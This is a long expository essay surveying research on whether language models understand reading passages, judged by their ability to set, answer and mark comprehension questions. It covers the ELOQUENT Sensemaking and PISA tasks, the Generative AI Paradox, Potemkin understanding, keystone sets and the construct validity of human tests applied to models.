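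In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), an instructor wrote 32 quiz and exam questions for a course and used ChatGPT to produce alternatives to 24 of them. Students were right 83 percent of the time on the instructor's questions and 74 percent on ChatGPT's, which could mean that ChatGPT's were harder or less clear. Students could hardly tell which were which. ChatGPT's questions were closer to the wording of the textbook, as we would expect if it was turning sentences into questions, but this doesn't establish how it produced them. The instructor often rejected several attempts before accepting one, so the final questions also depended a good deal on human judgement.

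Da Silva and Eicher cite two 2025 studies in which model-written questions did not always match the level of thinking the researchers had requested, and may have clustered at the lower levels. Partly for this reason, their own 2026 experiment on passages in different languages also used 10,389 questions that the articles' authors and editors had written for human readers. This let them check whether their results depended on machine-written questions.

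### Can models tell what a question measures?

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 looked at whether models have some idea of what the questions they write test, as a teacher who sets a good question usually does.

Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, took 776 statements from English exams for Chinese students, who have to decide whether each statement is true according to a passage. Three experts labelled how much of the passage a reader needs to judge each statement: one sentence, several sentences, or the whole passage, because it doesn't settle whether the statement is true. They also labelled how far each true statement departs from the wording of the passage, from repeating its words to requiring an inference. Eight models tried to assign the same labels. Their scores run from 0 to 100 and give each category equal weight.

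| What the models had to judge | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the passage is needed | 74.8 (GPT-4o) | 87.0 |
| Distance from the wording, three levels | 82.0 (Mistral, 24 billion weights) | 84.9 |
| Distance from the wording, five levels | 61.3 (GPT-4o) | 83.0 |

The experts' scores are probably too high, because the researchers derived the correct labels from the experts' own first attempts. Still, the models made some strange mistakes. When a passage said "She bought a bag of diamonds from Africa" and the statement was "The diamonds were bought from Africa," GPT-4o found the right sentence but wrote that the words were in exactly the same order.

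The models were especially bad at counting the sentences a reader needs. The best score was 47.7, and their counts tended to be too low. Hwang and colleagues tested one model with and without longer reasoning, and the longer reasoning didn't help. They conclude that models can answer correctly without recognising how they reached the answer. That may be true, but many good readers also couldn't say how many sentences they had relied on.

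Other researchers got better results when they asked models about difficulty. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension Question Difficulty* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o did very well at classifying reading questions by difficulty, though the narrow range of their ratings may hide finer differences.

Difficulty is only part of what makes a question useful. If half of the pupils get an item right, but they are no better at reading than the other half, the item says nothing about who reads well. Examiners therefore also calculate an item's discrimination:

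> discrimination = correlation between getting the item right and the total test score

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, asked 42 models to predict this figure for 793 Cambridge English exam items with results from real test-takers. Each model made predictions under four prompts, one plain and three that told it to act as a weak, average or strong candidate. At each exam level, the researchers compared the models' ranking of the items with the ranking from test-takers' results. The median correlation was 0.012, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, and the best of the 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.172.

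Chen and colleagues got better results by having the models take the test. They treated each combination of model and prompt as a candidate, and calculated each item's discrimination from the candidates' answers. The correlation with the human figures rose to 0.231. The increase came mainly from differences between the models, which could be in architecture or training data as well as ability. Telling a model to act as a weak candidate rather than a strong one lowered its accuracy by only 0.56 percentage points on average.

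This suggests that models in 2026 are poor at predicting which readers will go wrong on a question. But discrimination may be hard to judge from the text of an item. Programs the researchers trained on items with known figures also had correlations near zero within each level, and it isn't clear that experienced examiners would do much better. Predicting pupils' mistakes also takes knowledge of pupils, which someone can lack and still understand the passage well.

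### Grammar as part of understanding

One could argue that grammar is part of understanding, although so far it has appeared as a way to avoid it. A reader who knows that the gostak does the distimming has understood something that a person who knows no English has not. The Russian linguist Lev Shcherba made a similar point with a sentence of invented words that had real Russian endings. In English it would be something like "The glocky kuzdra shteckly budled the bocker and is kurdyaking the bockerling." We don't know what these creatures are, but we can tell that one of them has finished doing something to another and is now doing something else to what sounds like its young.

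Ingraham accepted some of this. He thought that words are connected partly in the same way as things are, so people can make some progress by following the words alone. In another lecture he described accountants who work with numerals all year without thinking about numbers, and he considered their skill very useful.

This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it makes it more important to know how much understanding a question shows. "What did her brother light?" shows at most that the writer has worked out who did what in one sentence. To ask how he got dough on his boots without touching the bowl, the writer has to combine several sentences with a fact about dough. We can compare such questions by how little a writer would need to understand to produce them. By that standard, many good questions are weak evidence of understanding, whether a model or a pupil wrote them.

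## Experiments in which models set, answer and mark questions

Someone who understands a passage well enough to ask a good question about it can usually also answer the question and tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that writes questions from stock phrases, or from the grammar of single sentences, may be unable to do either, so some researchers have tested all three abilities together.

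### The Sensemaking task

In 2025 the ELOQUENT lab, which runs open competitions for language models at the European conference CLEF, held one modelled on a classroom exam. Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, describe three roles:

- *Teacher* systems receive a text and write questions about it, with reference answers if possible.
- *Student* systems receive the text and the questions, and answer from the text alone.
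- *Evaluator* systems receive the text, a question and an answer, and score the answer from 0 to 100.

The organisers assumed that if a system can write questions that test the understanding of arbitrary material, it probably understands that material. They specified "arbitrary" because many systems can write questions by imitating those they have seen about similar texts, which won't work for every text. They applied the same reasoning to answering questions and marking answers.

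No competition can use arbitrary material, only a selection. The organisers took theirs from seven sources:

- fact-checks of statements by Czech politicians, from the project Demagog.cz
- a 19th-century book arguing that the Earth is flat
- a textbook on machine translation
- a university lecture by Bojar
- German popular science and speeches from the European Parliament
- Ukrainian high-school biology textbooks
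- a world history textbook.

They also supplied everything as English text, using software to translate it and transcribe the recordings. The biology and history textbooks are poorly suited to the purpose, because models have seen many questions about such books. The flat-earth book is a better choice, because a model that relies on what it has learnt about the Earth will answer incorrectly.

Four teams took part, and each role had only two valid submissions. For comparison, the organisers also ran GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, in all three roles. The teams' models had between 1.5 and 27 billion weights and mostly did little or no reasoning before they answered, so their results are a poor guide to how the leading models of 2026 would perform.

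### Good questions with poor answers

The organisers found it hard to judge the questions. They first tried an automatic measure of how relevant and varied each set of questions was and how evenly it covered the text. The measure barely distinguished the four sources of questions, whose average ranks were between 2.47 and 2.50 on a scale from 1 to 4. It was of little use because it did not detect that one of the systems, based on Mistral 7B, often asked about a completely different part of the text.

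A language model then served as judge, comparing three sets of questions at a time and picking the best and the worst. Average ranks in the table can range from 1 (worst) to 3 (best).

| Questions written by | Judged by GPT-4.1 mini | Judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judged by GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2.69 | 2.55 | 2.48 |
| The creators of the texts | 2.15 | 2.17 | 1.95 |
| DeepSeek and Llama | 1.77 | 1.93 | 1.78 |
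| Mistral | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.83 |

GPT-4.1 nano had an advantage because the organisers had fixed its problems using the same texts as the competition. When they revised the rankings by hand for one document from each source, the questions by DeepSeek and Llama moved ahead of those by the creators of the texts. The sets of questions differed so much that the organisers found them hard to compare.

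While browsing the results, Šindelář and Bojar noticed that the teacher systems wrote acceptable questions but generally very poor reference answers. They inferred that the models probably formed questions from shallow cues "rather than processing the underlying meaning of the material". That conclusion would follow if the models had tried to answer their own questions and failed, but at least one team's system may not have tried to answer its own.

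That team was LLMinds, which entered the DeepSeek and Llama questions. Its reference answers were unedited excerpts from the source text. Sajdoková, Macek and colleagues (2025), in *Team LLMinds Submission for ELOQUENT Sensemaking Task*, give examples from the lecture on machine translation. One question asks what can replace longer sequences when evaluating translations, and the reference answer is a sentence from the transcript that begins "We can focus on characters instead of words". The answer is in there, but nobody has put it in a form that fits the question. The team's description of its pipeline includes an optional step in which a model picks the passage that supports an answer, and no step in which a model writes one. (The team also names a different Llama model from the one in the organisers' overview, so it isn't even certain which models wrote the questions.)

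GPT-4.1 nano's instructions may have made its reference answers worse. The model had to give five distinct answers to every question or, if it couldn't, repeat answers in different words. A person who had to give five answers to "Where were the boots when the dough ran over?" would also write some bad ones.

Other parts of the team's work give better evidence of shallow processing. According to the overview, the questions were based on the excerpts, so the system may have been turning single sentences into questions, much as Heilman and Smith's program did. The pipeline's ranking also gave some preference to questions that shared more words with the text. The team's student system, which used other models, gave almost the same sentence in answer to two different questions about the design of a neural network, one about the purpose of a decoder and the other about why residual connections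 matter. It seems to have copied from a related part of the text. But this system first searched the text for relevant pieces of 100 words, so the repeated answer may be due to a failed search rather than a model's failure to understand the text.

A fairer test of the inference would be to give a model its own questions again with the whole text, simply ask it to answer them, and have people mark the answers.

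### Students that match words

The organisers scored the students' answers by ROUGE-L recall. This is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference answer, divided by the length of the reference answer. On questions written by experts, GPT-4.1 nano scored 57 out of 100 and the LLMinds system 40. The other team's system, based on Llama 3, scored only 4, mainly because it left most questions unanswered.

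One person also briefly marked one set of answers per source on a scale from 1 to 5. On correctness, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 3.35 and LLMinds 2.78. Both scored about 4.4 on the German material but only 2.8 and 1.6 respectively on the flat-earth book, as we would expect if what they had learnt about the Earth interfered with their answers. But they also did badly on Ukrainian biology (2.6 and 2.3), where the text should mostly agree with what they had learnt.

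The most informative results come from the fact-checks. In one task, the student received an explanation of why a claim was true or false, along with up to five statements by the same politician, and had to say which statement the explanation was about and whether that statement was true. The organisers found that students picked the right statement 83 percent of the time when it shared clearly more words with the explanation than any other statement did, and 44 percent of the time otherwise.

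This suggests they were matching words, especially names of ministries and politicians. But a person would also find it easier to connect two texts that mention the same ministry, and Šindelář and Bojar accept that the two groups of cases may differ in meaning as well as in wording. Even when shared words didn't help, the students did better than random guessing among five statements, which would be right about 20 percent of the time. To separate the explanations, one could replace the shared names with descriptions ("the ministry responsible for employment") and see how far accuracy falls.

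A second comparison used the reverse task, in which the student received one statement and up to five explanations. Some explanations included the fact that the fact-checkers rated the statement "as true" or "as untrue". The students judged the truth of the statement correctly in 58 percent of cases with such an explanation and in 41 percent of cases without one. The organisers had expected a much larger difference, because these explanations gave the answer, and concluded that the systems hadn't understood what the quoted words indicated.

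A difference of 17 points is not negligible, though, and a student who picked the wrong explanation could read its verdict correctly and still give the wrong answer. The organisers' two interpretations are also in tension. They took it as a sign that students didn't understand the text both when students relied on shared words and when they failed to rely on the words "as untrue". Yet looking for "as untrue" is also a shortcut, and a very simple program could do it. The results show that the systems were bad at the task more clearly than they show why.

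### Marking damaged answers

An evaluator that understands the text should give very low scores to nonsense. To test this, the organisers damaged some of the items. They shuffled the words of answers, paired questions and answers with a text of another kind, replaced or scrambled questions, and matched good answers with the wrong questions. The table shows the average scores given by Gemma 3 (a Google model with 27 billion weights), Mistral 7B and GPT-4.1 nano.

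| What the evaluator marked | Gemma 3 | Mistral 7B | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' answers to experts' questions | 94.7 | 72.7 | 80.9 |
| All undamaged items | 82.9 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| Answers with shuffled words, or a text of another kind | 32.9 | 55.4 | 13.3 |
| Wrong question or damaged question, first set | 59.4 | 57.7 | 26.4 |
| Wrong question or damaged question, second set | 67.4 | 58.8 | 49.4 |

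One of the last two rows is for good answers to the wrong question and the other is for questions that the organisers had replaced or scrambled, but the overview's captions and text conflict about which is which. Either way, Gemma gave an average of at least 59 points to items that mostly deserved close to none.

Some damaged items did deserve a high score. The organisers gave the students a text about the election committee of the Czech Pirate Party and asked them how genetically modified bacteria produce human insulin. GPT-4.1 nano replied that the text didn't contain the answer, and Gemma rightly gave it 100. But Gemma also gave 95 to the Llama 3 system, which had explained the process from memory. The explanation may well be accurate, but none of it is in the text. In another example, two students named the right statement but called it false when it was true, and Gemma gave both of them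 100.

Mistral hardly distinguished good items from damaged ones. Its scores varied almost as widely as the scale allows, so it must have given nearly every item either 0 or 100. GPT-4.1 nano did best with shuffled answers but made a strange mistake in one set of fact-checks, giving the experts' answers an average of 45 and the students' answers 78.

A model can give a bad answer a suitably low score even when it has misread that answer. Lutsai, Thér and colleagues (2025), who entered Gemma in the task, give an example in *ELOQUENT Sensemaking Task*. The question was about trade in the Roman Empire, and the answer was about treating dehydration in hospital. Gemma gave the answer 10 points, which is about right. But in its explanation, Gemma mistook the source text, a full chapter on the Roman Empire, for the answer, and gave that as the reason for awarding the lowest possible score, which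 is 0.

These faults make it hard to work out from an evaluator's scores how many answers were right. If right and wrong answers each have a typical score, then

> share of right answers = (average score − score for wrong answers) ÷ (score for right answers − score for wrong answers)

Suppose Gemma typically gives a right answer 94.7, as it did with the experts' answers. Its average of 82.9 on undamaged items would then mean that 81 percent of the answers were right if wrong answers get 32.9, or 57 percent if wrong answers get 67.4. Students' mistakes, unlike shuffled words, are usually relevant to the text, so 57 percent may be closer to the truth.

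Šindelář and Bojar suspect that the evaluators confused correctness with similarity of topic. They suggest asking judges to compare answers instead of scoring each one alone, partly because judges' rankings of question sets stayed stable when the judge or the prompt order changed. They did not test this suggestion or try damaged questions on the judges that produced those rankings. A judge that always prefers the longer set of questions would also give stable rankings.

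### Questions about a model's own text

Two years earlier, West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, had proposed a general reason why models might write well about things they don't understand. People usually have to understand a subject before they can write about it like an expert. Models learn to reproduce expert writing directly, so they may acquire the ability to write it without the understanding, or before it. If *g* is how well someone generates responses in a task *t* and *u* is how well they show understanding of it, the hypothesis is that

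> if *g*(person, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*), then *u*(person, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > *ε*

where *ε* is a reasonably large margin. In other words, a person who wrote as well as the model would understand a good deal more.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two ways. In one, the *selective* test, a model first produced its own response, such as a summary of an article or the next line of a dialogue, and then had to pick the right response from several candidates. On 10 of 13 sets of language tasks, at least one model was better than people at producing responses but worse at picking them. Both models showed this pattern on 7 sets.

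GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article 100 percent of the time when the wrong summaries were about something else, but only 19 percent of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People did well in both cases. If there were no more than four summaries to choose from, 19 percent is worse than guessing, so something about the wrong summaries must have made the model more likely to choose them.

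The *interrogative* test resembles Turing's oral examination. A model wrote a text, people checked that it met the requirements, and the model then answered questions about it. For instance, it wrote an article to fit a given summary and then had to pick the best summary of that article. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made frequent mistakes, more than people who read the same texts. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentions only one design.

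This is better evidence than the reference answers in the Sensemaking task, because the models did try to answer and people showed that the questions were answerable. A model that contradicts its own story about the house can't have had an accurate situation model to draw on when it answered. It may have had one while writing, but then we can't infer from the writing what the model will be able to do with the text afterwards.

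The comparison with people is less secure. The researchers assumed that people can answer simple questions about what they themselves have written, without testing it. In the selective test, the human responses came from the people who had originally written the test material, and other people did the picking, so the experiment never compared one person's writing with the same person's understanding. Writing and picking also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to understanding. There are many acceptable ways to continue a dialogue, and a writer needs only one of them, while someone who picks from a list has to reject every near miss. People face the same difference, which is why the human scores matter so much here. (The paper also cites studies in which models successfully found and corrected mistakes in their own output, which is hard to explain if they always understand less than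 they can write.)

Stronger models have since closed much of the gap that West and his co-authors found in picking answers. On QuALITY, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only about three points when Eltahir's group gave it a longer list with more tempting options. In Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions, the five best models of late 2026 did better on a single try than human volunteers, whereas the paradox requires humans to do better. But none of these tests included questions about the models' own writing. In the 2025 study that introduced the term "Potemkin understanding", models newer than GPT-4 still often disagreed with themselves when they marked answers to questions they had written. The best models also occasionally fail on close variants of easy questions, so a model could still write a good text and get a detail of it wrong, though far less often than GPT-4 did.

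### One model in every role

Having a single model write the questions, answer them and mark the answers needs no people and can cover any number of texts, but the three steps can agree because they share an error. Suppose that a model misreads the story about Marta and takes "the leather" to be the seat of a chair. It writes a question about what the dough dripped on, gives "the chair" as the reference answer, answers "the chair" when it takes the test, and gives itself full marks.

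The model also chooses what to ask, so if it hasn't inferred that the boots must have been under the shelf, it is unlikely to ask where they were. Matuschak found the gaps in his own reading because he hadn't written the questions himself.

Different models can share errors too. In the Sensemaking task, Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano put 82 percent of ordinary student answers in the same third of the scale, and 85 percent of answers to questions with shuffled words. Šindelář and Bojar had hoped that disagreement between judges could reveal faulty items, and they count this result against the idea. It may be weaker evidence than they think, because agreement alone doesn't show that the judges were wrong. Many scrambled questions are still intelligible, so the judges may have been right to accept the answers.

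Disagreement shows that there is an error, but not where it is. If a model gives its own answer 20 points out of 100, the answer may be bad, or the model may have marked a good answer badly. Llama 3.3, which Lutsai and colleagues tried before Gemma, often gave correct answers no points, so anyone who saw only the scores would have thought the answers were wrong.

Replacing the model's work with experts' work in one role at a time helps to find the fault. If the model gives low scores to experts' answers, the marking is at fault. If it marks those correctly but fails experts' questions, it has trouble answering. The Sensemaking organisers had both kinds of expert material for some of their texts. All three evaluators gave the experts' answers higher scores on average than the students' answers, so this check alone would have missed most of their unreliability, which appeared mainly in the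 tests with damaged items.

The rankings of the questions show no sign of a model favouring its own work, which is a common concern. GPT-4.1 nano gave its own questions a lower average rank (2.48) than either of the other judges did. Its fault as a judge was that it could hardly tell Mistral's questions, many of which were about the wrong part of the text, from those by the creators of the texts. A similar concern about favouritism applies to da Silva and Eicher's study of passages in different languages, where one DeepSeek model wrote the automatic questions and a related one was among the five that answered them.

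A high score means even less when the judge has helped to shape the questions. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a pipeline that has generated 9,074 school test items, of which 97.8 percent satisfied its evaluator. The pipeline feeds every verdict back into later prompts, as a rule or as an example to follow or avoid. This is a sensible way to produce acceptable items, but the score mainly measures how well the generator has learnt to satisfy that evaluator. About a dozen fixed rules on format were enough for at least 98 percent of the multiple-choice items to pass, so the evaluator can't have required much beyond those rules and what the models could already do.

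*Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design* (2026) compared models' verdicts on generated questions with an expert's. No model, large or small, matched the expert's balance between accepting and rejecting questions. Some accepted too many, and others rejected almost all those the expert had rated highly.

### Writing items for PISA

For 2026 the ELOQUENT lab replaced Sensemaking with the PISA quiz task, which it developed with the OECD. In *ELOQUENT Lab at CLEF 2026*, Karlgren, Barrett and colleagues (2026) say the task aims to test whether a model can write and score quizzes without bringing in general knowledge from its training. The task has two parts: writing test items for a given text and scoring students' responses to them. Developers of the real PISA tests judge the items.

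The ELOQUENT lab lists eight reading processes that the items should test, including drawing inferences across several sources and assessing how credible a text is. The judges also check whether each item matches the process and difficulty level that the model gave for it. Producing items that match could be the hardest part, because GPT-4o wrote the requested type of question less than half the time when Ma and colleagues tested it.

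The lab gives all participants a prompt to start from, which tries to rule out many of the shortcuts in advance. It tells the model that

- nobody should be able to answer a question by matching patterns alone
- the right option should not repeat a phrase from the text
- each wrong option should come from something in the text or from a plausible misconception, for example by reversing a claim or crediting it to the wrong source
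- every answer needs exact quotations from the text to support it.

The quotations are useful because a judge can check in seconds whether they exist and support the answer. The advice on wrong options makes the results harder to interpret. An expert who thinks of reversing a claim to catch careless readers shows some insight into how people misread, but a model that does so here is following an instruction. Participants may also rewrite the prompt and use any model, so the competition compares whole systems, including the skill of the people who built them.

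The prompt also includes an instruction to avoid questions about what is *not* in the text. This is reasonable for a school test, where such questions tend to confuse students, but it excludes one of the better ways to find out whether a question writer has noticed a gap in the text.

The organisers set a May 2026 deadline for submissions and scheduled a workshop in Jena for 21 to 24 September. The lab's website gives the criteria and timetable but no results.

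*Generating multiple-choice items for a B2 English reading test with GPT-4* reports an earlier trial in which the model wrote 164 items on six authentic texts for Catalonia's state language schools. The items were meant to test the more demanding kinds of reading. Experts reviewed them, and 775 people then answered them. Some items had flaws that came from misreading the text. Such a flaw is better evidence about comprehension than a high rating, because a model can write a good item without understanding the passage, but an item based on a misreading shows that something failed in that case.

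Human judges avoid the risk that the question writer and the marker share an error, but they can't see how a model arrived at a question. A question they rate as excellent might still fit any other text on the same subject. The organisers could check this by swapping in another passage on that subject and seeing whether the question still fits.

Scoring students' answers may be easier for models than writing questions, provided they learn from people's marks. The OECD's *AI scoring for international large-scale assessments using a deep learning model* trained models on human-scored answers to reading and science questions. The distribution of the models' scores was very close to that of human scores, and most questions behaved much the same under both, although a few did not. Similar distributions don't guarantee that the models marked each answer correctly, because a point too many for one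 student can cancel out a point too few for another.

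## Whether tests made for people measure the same thing in models

PISA's developers can say roughly what a score means for a 15-year-old because many have taken the test. A pupil who does well can probably also follow a newspaper article or a lease. The same score may mean less for a language model, which could have got it in a way no pupil would.

In psychology, a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. This depends on who takes the test as well as on the questions, so a reading test can have high construct validity for pupils but low validity for models.

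### Six aspects of construct validity

Sugawara and colleagues apply the psychologist Samuel Messick's six aspects of construct validity to reading tests for machines. The last column shows how a test on the story about Marta could fall short on each.

| Aspect | What a reading test needs | How a test could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Questions that cover every level of comprehension | Every question asks for a phrase from the story |
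| Substantive | Right answers that come from the intended process | A model says that the warmth made the dough rise, but only because dough usually rises in the warm |
| Structural | Scores that reflect the parts of the ability | One total hides the fact that a model gets every question about wording right and every question about causes wrong |
| Generalisability | Reliable results that carry over to other texts and tests | A model that does well on this story fails on a similar one about a pan of milk |
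| External | Scores that relate to other measures as expected | A model with full marks can't summarise the story |
| Consequential | Scores that people can safely act on | A hospital uses the model to read patients' letters because of its score, and one misleading sentence in a letter throws it off |

### Whether the answer comes from the intended process

Sugawara and colleagues consider the substantive aspect the most important, because comprehension involves many steps that an answer doesn't reveal. They don't think studying a model's internal workings would be enough. If a reader can answer a question by finding the only place name in the passage, the question is a poor test of comprehension, however well we understand the model that answered it.

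One remedy is to write questions that can't be answered with a shortcut, but it is hard to say what counts as a shortcut. A pattern that holds only within one test's data is clearly a bias, but one that holds throughout everyday life, such as dough rising in a warm place, is common sense that readers need. Removing every question that such knowledge helps to answer would eliminate many of the questions about causes. Sugawara and colleagues therefore want test makers to decide first what knowledge the test should draw on. For example, to test whether a reader can give up a usual assumption, test makers should drop the questions that a reader could answer correctly by relying on it.

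Test makers can also check what a question requires of people by removing information from the passage. For example, they can replace every pronoun in the story with the same meaningless word. If people can still answer the question, it doesn't require them to work out who the pronouns refer to.

Another remedy is to test the intermediate steps. Before asking why Marta had to scrape the leather, an examiner could ask where the boots were drying, what was above them and what the heat did to the dough, and give credit only if all the answers are right. A model could still find each answer by a shortcut, but it would probably need several different shortcuts. Asking the model to explain its answer is less reliable, because the explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer.

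It is not obvious what the "intended process" should be for a machine. Sugawara and colleagues explicitly do not require machines to imitate human comprehension. A reasonable compromise is to require the same intermediate results, however the model gets them. On this view, a model that explains the mess must have worked out that the boots were under the shelf, but it need not have done so in the way a person would. (Evidence from inside a model can help to check this.)

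*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that seems to call on different processes in people and models. The researchers had 195 people and nine models solve mathematics problems and grade other solutions. Some of these solutions reached the right answer by bad reasoning, such as a missing step, steps in random order, a circular argument, or reliance on information that the problem didn't give. Graders could award up to three points, and the researchers counted any lower score as noticing a flaw.

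| | Problems solved | Sound solutions accepted | Right answers with bad reasoning rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 83.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 | at least 94.7% | at least 90.5% | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | at least 94.7% | at least 90.5% | 83.4% |

The models' written reasoning suggests that they often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the solution's answer matched theirs. This works well on most homework, where bad reasoning tends to produce a wrong answer. All nine models rejected at least 97.4 percent of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. So a grading test made of ordinary homework could show that a person can follow an argument, but show only that a model can solve the problem.

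The comparison somewhat favors people, because they graded only the easier problems. People's grading was also close to chance when a step was missing, and it is debatable whether a grader should always deduct a point for that. Claude Fable 5 did better than people on every measure in the table, so not all models have this weakness.

### Keystone sets

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that short exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways, which might not be true of models. Nobody can check every judgement a pupil might make about haiku. But a pupil who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, not 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake every time, so a few questions are enough to reveal it.

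They define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function that labels every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid. Let *c* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of all interpretations that people may have, including the mistaken ones. A *keystone set* *S* is a smallest set of questions for which

> if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

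In other words, only a person who has grasped the concept would answer the whole set correctly.

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. Suppose people get this concept wrong in only two ways.

| Interpretation | Was 1900 a leap year? | Was 2000? | Will 2028 be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person who thinks every fourth year is one | Yes (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
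| Person who thinks century years never are | No | No (wrong) | Yes |
| Model | No | Yes | No (wrong) |

The questions about 1900 and 2000 form a keystone set. Asking only one of them would let one of the mistaken people pass, but anyone who gets both right must have the correct rule, so an examiner doesn't need to ask about 2028. The model also gets both right, perhaps because explanations of leap years nearly always discuss 1900 and 2000 and it has retained those answers, but it gets 2028 wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *Potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress visitors.

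A keystone set is therefore a valid test for models if models can misunderstand the concept only in ways that people do. The test is still valid if people also make mistakes that models never make.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often pass exams by memorising definitions and standard problems. The table could have another row, for a person who remembers from a quiz that 1900 wasn't a leap year and 2000 was, but doesn't know the rule. With that row, the two questions would not be a keystone set even for people. The post also points out that the paper offers no way to prove that a set of questions is a keystone set. Nobody can therefore identify one without knowing a good deal about the mistakes people make, though this doesn't make the definition wrong.

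### Defining a concept and using it

In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a keystone set of one question, which asked for a concept's definition. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly.

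| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme? | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generating | Write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Complete this haiku so that it is a true example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first failure rate is twice the share of wrong answers. Guessing on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the share to make a rate of 1 equivalent to guessing. They didn't double the other two rates, because guessing hardly helps with those tasks. The LessWrong post objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger, but it then halves all three columns, which makes the models look better at generating and editing than they were.

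In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to rhyme when it had to use the scheme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers. They also tried a stricter keystone set, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only slightly better on further questions, so easily memorised definitions don't fully explain the problem.

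The main weakness of the experiment is that no people did the tasks for comparison. Some of the tasks look hard enough that a student who understands the concept could still make mistakes. In one, the model had to invent a game with nine possible outcomes, of which a specified number had to be Pareto optimal (nobody could do better without someone else doing worse), sometimes without using any number twice. Two of the models failed every generating task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none in psychology.

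In other tasks, the right answer was debatable. To test classification in psychology, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The task was to decide whether each writer showed a particular bias, such as catastrophising, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as correct. Six of the seven models had their highest classification failure rates on these posts.

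The missing comparison matters because the argument assumes that people who can define a concept will hardly ever misapply it. If they often misapply it, then either a definition isn't a keystone set for people or a wrong answer doesn't always show a misunderstanding. The LessWrong post says human results would have been useful too, but calls it doubtful that people would fail 20 to 30 percent of the time, and it accepts the experiment as some evidence that models generalise badly. That seems fair, at least for the simpler tasks.

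*KLEAR* (2026) found a similar gap between knowing and applying in newer models. It tested eight models on Korean questions at three levels, which required the same knowledge but applied it in increasingly difficult ways. For three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge made up 37.3 percent of the errors at the lowest level and 76.9 percent at the highest. When the models received the necessary knowledge with the question, all but one got at least 83.3 percent right at the middle level, but scores at the highest level ranged from 62.7 to 94.3 percent. People would probably also find the harder applications more difficult, so these results are better evidence that the gap exists than that it is unique to models.

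### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like the person who thinks that century years are never leap years. To check this, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether each text was an example. They again doubled the rate of disagreement, and called the result incoherence. It ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, so o3-mini gave inconsistent answers in about 1.5 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 32 percent. The average was 0.22, or 11 percent. GPT-4o's errors can't all come from one consistent misunderstanding.

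A further test let models do nearly all the work:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.
2. If it is right, it writes five more questions about the same concept.
3. It answers each new question, then rewrites its answer to include a subtle error.
4. In separate queries, it marks the answers as correct or incorrect.

A disagreement is any case where the model rejects an answer it generated as correct or accepts one it generated as incorrect. The average result was 0.62, but this figure is also doubled, so the actual rate of disagreement was about 31 percent.

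Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound on the true failure rate. If a model rejects its own answer, they argue, either the answer or the marking was wrong, and either error shows a misunderstanding. The true rate could be higher because a model may also accept its own wrong answer. The table tests this argument on the question of whether 1900 was a leap year, which it was not.

| The model tried to give | Its answer | Its mark | Result | What went wrong |
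|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Yes | Incorrect | Disagreement | The answer |
| The right answer | No | Incorrect | Disagreement | The marking |
| The right answer | Yes | Correct | Agreement | Both, but the test misses it |
| A wrong answer | Yes | Correct | Disagreement | The marking |
| A wrong answer | No | Correct | Disagreement | Only the attempt to be wrong |

The first four rows fit the argument, but the last one doesn't. In that row, the model gave the right answer and marked it correctly. Its only failure was not making a mistake on request, which the test counts as a misunderstanding of leap years. Even if anyone who really understands leap years can get one wrong on purpose, a model might fail to do so for other reasons, such as training that discourages false answers. It might also have started with a wrong answer and accidentally corrected it when trying to add an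 error.

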